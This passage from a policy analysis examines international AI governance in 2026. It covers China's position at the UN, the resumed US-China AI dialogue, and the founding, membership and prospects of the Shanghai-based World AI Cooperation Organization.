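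China's influence falls some way short of control, however. China has two of the panel's 40 members, and the co-chairs who wrote the Geneva summary came from El Salvador and Estonia. Wang's veto proposal would also, in principle, let other countries override China. That would be a real concession from a Chinese author, but a smaller one than it looks, because in recent decades China has usually cast its vetoes together with Russia, and two vetoes would still be final under Wang's rule.

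Critics have a more concrete example in the negotiation of the Compact, when China sought more state control of the internet, according to press reports from the time. If governments alone ran the internet's technical systems, they could censor it more easily, and the engineers, companies and civil society groups that now help run those systems would lose influence. A government could make the same demand about AI in the name of sovereignty. Jia defined digital sovereignty more mildly in Geneva, as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

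In the final Compact, member states kept internet governance open to non-governmental groups and included commitments on human rights. This suggests that negotiating among 193 countries can restrain China as well as help it. But the critics can fairly reply that the outcome depended on other governments taking part and arguing their case. When the United States withdraws from such talks, China faces one fewer strong opponent.

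### Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could also settle some questions between themselves. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it more as preparation for further talks than as a source of results. Even there, China stressed the UN's role as the main channel for AI governance. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

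The talks then lapsed for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Progress since then has been modest but real:

- **September 2026:** Officials held the first new dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
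- **November 2026:** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

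The military agreement is broader than the nuclear one of 2024, but also vaguer. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or merely approves a computer-generated list. Bessent's account mentions no way to check compliance. The warning channel may prove more useful, because it gives officials someone to call when a system causes harm across a border, and neither side has to reveal much in advance.

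Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. The subjects of the talks support this argument, since a misread military incident would hurt both governments whichever was ahead in AI. The UN panel and Dialogue cannot deal with military AI, so the talks do not compete with them on that subject.

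Wang's columns, interview and Munich speeches all came before the agreement of May 2026, so they cannot show what he thinks of it. He had earlier suggested that Washington and Beijing discuss how to maintain the UN and reform the WTO, which implies that he would see direct talks more as a condition for governance through the UN than as a rival to it. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who served on the UN advisory body, takes a similar view of smaller forums. He says in CGTN's *Expert* (2025) that no single platform can solve every problem and that only the UN can bring the separate efforts together.

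For that to happen, the two powers would have to give others access to some of what they agree on. Methods for testing advanced models would help the UN panel and governments that cannot develop such methods themselves, and a warning about a dangerous system could matter just as much in Kenya or Indonesia. Bessent described the sharing of both methods and warnings as an exchange between the two governments.

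## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement a year later. Unlike the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, WAICO has its own treaty, so its members could in principle give it a budget, a staff and the power to make binding rules. It is still unclear how much of this they intend to do.

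### From proposal to treaty

Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended, according to CGAIG. According to a commentary from CCPIT (2025), a Chinese trade promotion agency, Li criticised AI governance as fragmented and warned that a few countries or companies might monopolise the technology.

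At the same conference, China released its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan repeats much of the 2023 Initiative, including respect for sovereignty and help for developing countries, and gives more attention to energy and the environment, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that day. In the plan, China also backs the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue.

According to China Daily's vocabulary column *每日一词* (2025), the government's first stated goal for the new organisation was a platform for matching supply with demand, through which China and other countries could cooperate on innovation. Such a platform would be more like a trade fair than a regulator. A health ministry that needed a diagnostic model, for example, might look for a supplier there.

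Xi Jinping first put the proposal to a multilateral summit on 1 November 2025, at the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC). CGAIG reports a positive response, but no country publicly committed to joining until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi announced the new body the next day, calling it an answer to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

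### What the members have agreed

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official summary of the treaty from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is tasked with promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It also names safe and ethical AI as an objective, but its list of functions includes no inspections, incident reports or licences.

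The official summary does not cover the organisation's organs, voting rules or budget, or how many states must ratify the agreement for it to take effect. The voting rules could matter a great deal. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank that China initiated and hosts in Beijing, votes depend largely on each member's capital, and China holds about a quarter of them, enough to block the most important decisions. One vote per member would make China formally equal to Dominica, although a country that hosts the staff and pays most of the bills could still influence the work in other ways.

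The resources offered so far come from China. Besides the 5,000 training places and the regional centres, Xi promised an AI-powered weather warning system, according to *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), in which the Slovak research institute CEIAS collected the views of three experts. One of them, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, thinks WAICO looks mostly like a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

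China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) treaty on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify it and that preparations to set up the organisation were continuing, as reported for Xinhua by Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which suggests that common rules will come later, if at all.

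### Wang's position and the comparison with CERN

Searches turned up no statement by Wang on a global AI organisation, before or after the Chinese proposal. Officially, WAICO will supplement the UN, which is to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Wang's general support for coalitions on single issues is compatible with that, but does not show what functions or members he would want an AI organisation to have.

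Wang's colleague Harvey Dzodin, a senior fellow at CCG, welcomed the proposal in a China Daily column in August 2025, and has compared the organisation with CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Neither Wang nor CCG as an institution is known to have adopted the comparison.

CERN's start in 1954 with only 12 member states is an encouraging precedent. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) explains that CERN's members contribute according to national income and that a council of member states decides the budget and programme. They have built machines that few of them could have afforded alone. WAICO's members have announced no comparable joint facility. A computing centre that all of them paid for and could use would bring the organisation much closer to CERN than courses and centres provided by China. CERN would still be a poor guide to rule-making, because it runs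 experiments and does not regulate what physicists do elsewhere.

### Who has joined

The 29 original signatories made up 15 percent of the UN's 193 member states. TNW reports that they included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, which brings the total to 37. On 9 November Guo said there were 38 founding members, just under 20 percent of the UN's membership.

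Treaty organisations often start small, and China has invited more countries to join WAICO, so the low percentage of countries that belong to it does not make it exclusive. Counting countries also understates its size. China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and Ethiopia alone have close to 30 percent of the world's people, although more than half of those live in China. Some members, such as Laos and Togo, rarely get a seat in the smaller AI forums that rich countries run.

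They also have practical reasons to join. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that AI is leaving behind. Blablová adds that American policy on foreign access to advanced models has been confusing and changeable, so China may look like the steadier supplier. Russia, Iran and Cuba, which have long faced American sanctions, have an even clearer interest in technology that the United States does not control.

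The larger problem is that no Western country signed, as The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* points out, so the United States, Britain and France are all absent. China has attracted Western countries before. Britain, Germany and Australia were among the AIIB's 57 founding members, despite American objections. Western relations with China have worsened since then, and governments probably see AI as more closely tied to national security than roads and power stations are.

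Growth alone may not bring Western countries into WAICO. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a private conversation in which a Chinese official said Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South. Chatham House already describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, though that label hardly fits Serbia or Belarus. If all 134 developing countries in the Group of 77, a UN caucus, joined, WAICO would cover more than two-thirds of the UN's members and could still lack every Western country.

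The absence of Western governments does little harm to training, because China can provide the courses itself. It matters more for technical standards. If WAICO and the EU adopted different ones, an Indonesian company that sold software at home and in Europe might have to meet both. Safety rules for the most advanced models would again not apply to American developers, except where they sell in member countries.

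### A supplement to the UN or a coalition beside it

In his China Daily column, Dzodin read the Action Plan as proposing a UN-led organisation. The founders instead created an independent one, which Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system. The founders commit to the purposes of the UN Charter, much as NATO's members do in their founding treaty, but this does not place either organisation under UN authority.

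WAICO could have closer ties to the UN without becoming a UN agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is also independent, but it reports to the General Assembly every year under a formal agreement. WAICO's members could promise similar reports or share their safety test results with the UN's scientific panel. The official summary of the treaty mentions no such arrangement.

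UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which gave the founders some recognition from the UN. His attendance is weak evidence that he approved of the organization's design, since its details were not public. Xinhua reported that in his November speech to the Security Council, he directed governments to the UN's own panel and Dialogue.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, sees WAICO as a parallel institution under Chinese leadership. He argues in the CEIAS collection that it does not need to replace the UN to be effective. Officials who train together and agree on standards in Shanghai could promote the same ideas in more influential forums. Blablová similarly expects China to gain a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

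If all 38 members voted together, they would have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. Voting as a bloc would not be improper, since the EU's 27 members also coordinate their positions at the UN. But if members adopted China's position to keep their access to Chinese technology, that would be a problem for Wang's kind of multilateralism. Brazil and Indonesia are large enough to resist such pressure, but Togo and Dominica would find it much harder.

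For now, WAICO is a coalition separate from the UN, though its members say they want to support the UN. They could show this by bringing their standards to the Global Dialogue while other countries can still change them. If they arrived with finished standards and a block of votes, governments outside WAICO would have good reason to see it as a rival to the UN.

### The case for binding rules

Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, makes the most ambitious argument for the organisation. Writing on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, eight days after the signing, Huang sets out what WAICO should become and does not analyse the agreement itself. He argues that national laws leave gaps because a model trained in one country can be in use in another within seconds, and that developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest. In his view, companies' voluntary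 promises do not solve this because nobody can enforce them.

Huang proposes that states first agree on a general treaty and later add protocols with stricter obligations, so that the treaty need not wait for agreement on everything. He would include safety standards for high-risk civilian uses, monitoring, a facility for evaluating the most advanced models, and a fund and shared computing power for poorer countries. Affected communities and developers would sit with governments on an advisory council, each group with an equal voice.

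He also borrows a modest idea from civil aviation, where countries that depart from international standards must notify the UN's aviation agency, and the resulting publicity encourages them to comply. WAICO could copy this fairly easily, since it would need no inspectors or penalties. Huang concedes that stronger arrangements are slow, noting that the IAEA's statute took years to negotiate and that disagreements among its members often cause deadlock.

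His argument about weak jurisdictions also counts against a treaty without the United States. If only WAICO's members accepted strict rules, developers would have a reason to stay out of those countries. A binding treaty might then burden Chinese companies but not their American competitors, which would make China less likely to agree to one.

Still, WAICO includes one of the two leading AI powers, and Chinese models are spreading quickly. Chatham House reports nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and notes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the July conference, ranked third on one index of model performance that August. Both are open-weight models, which users can download and modify. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and suggests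 that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests. Member governments could ask for the results before adopting a model. The tests would have to come before release, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Doubts about China's influence

Critics worry more about the values behind the rules than about the rules being weak. The Strategist warns that China wants to export standards that disregard human and political rights. Caster expects WAICO to make state control of information seem normal. Chatham House points out that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

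The treaty's official summary does not mention human rights, which lends these fears some support. In WAICO, unlike in the General Assembly in 2024, China faces no Western governments that would insist on human rights language, so members such as Brazil and South Africa would have to do so.

The Strategist also doubts that WAICO will succeed, noting that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but won little support. The comparison is not very close, because the space treaty asked states to give up military options, whereas WAICO offers training and, as far as its members have disclosed, asks for little in return. WAICO will therefore probably attract more countries, but their joining is weak evidence that they would accept demanding obligations later.

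Blablová thinks Chinese norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's documents. That would depend on an uncertain supply of cheap models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that companies struggle to charge for models that anyone can download, and that Chinese developers may lack the profits to keep competing. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. A member government that built its public services on these models would need a guarantee of continued access, and the official summary of the treaty does not include one.
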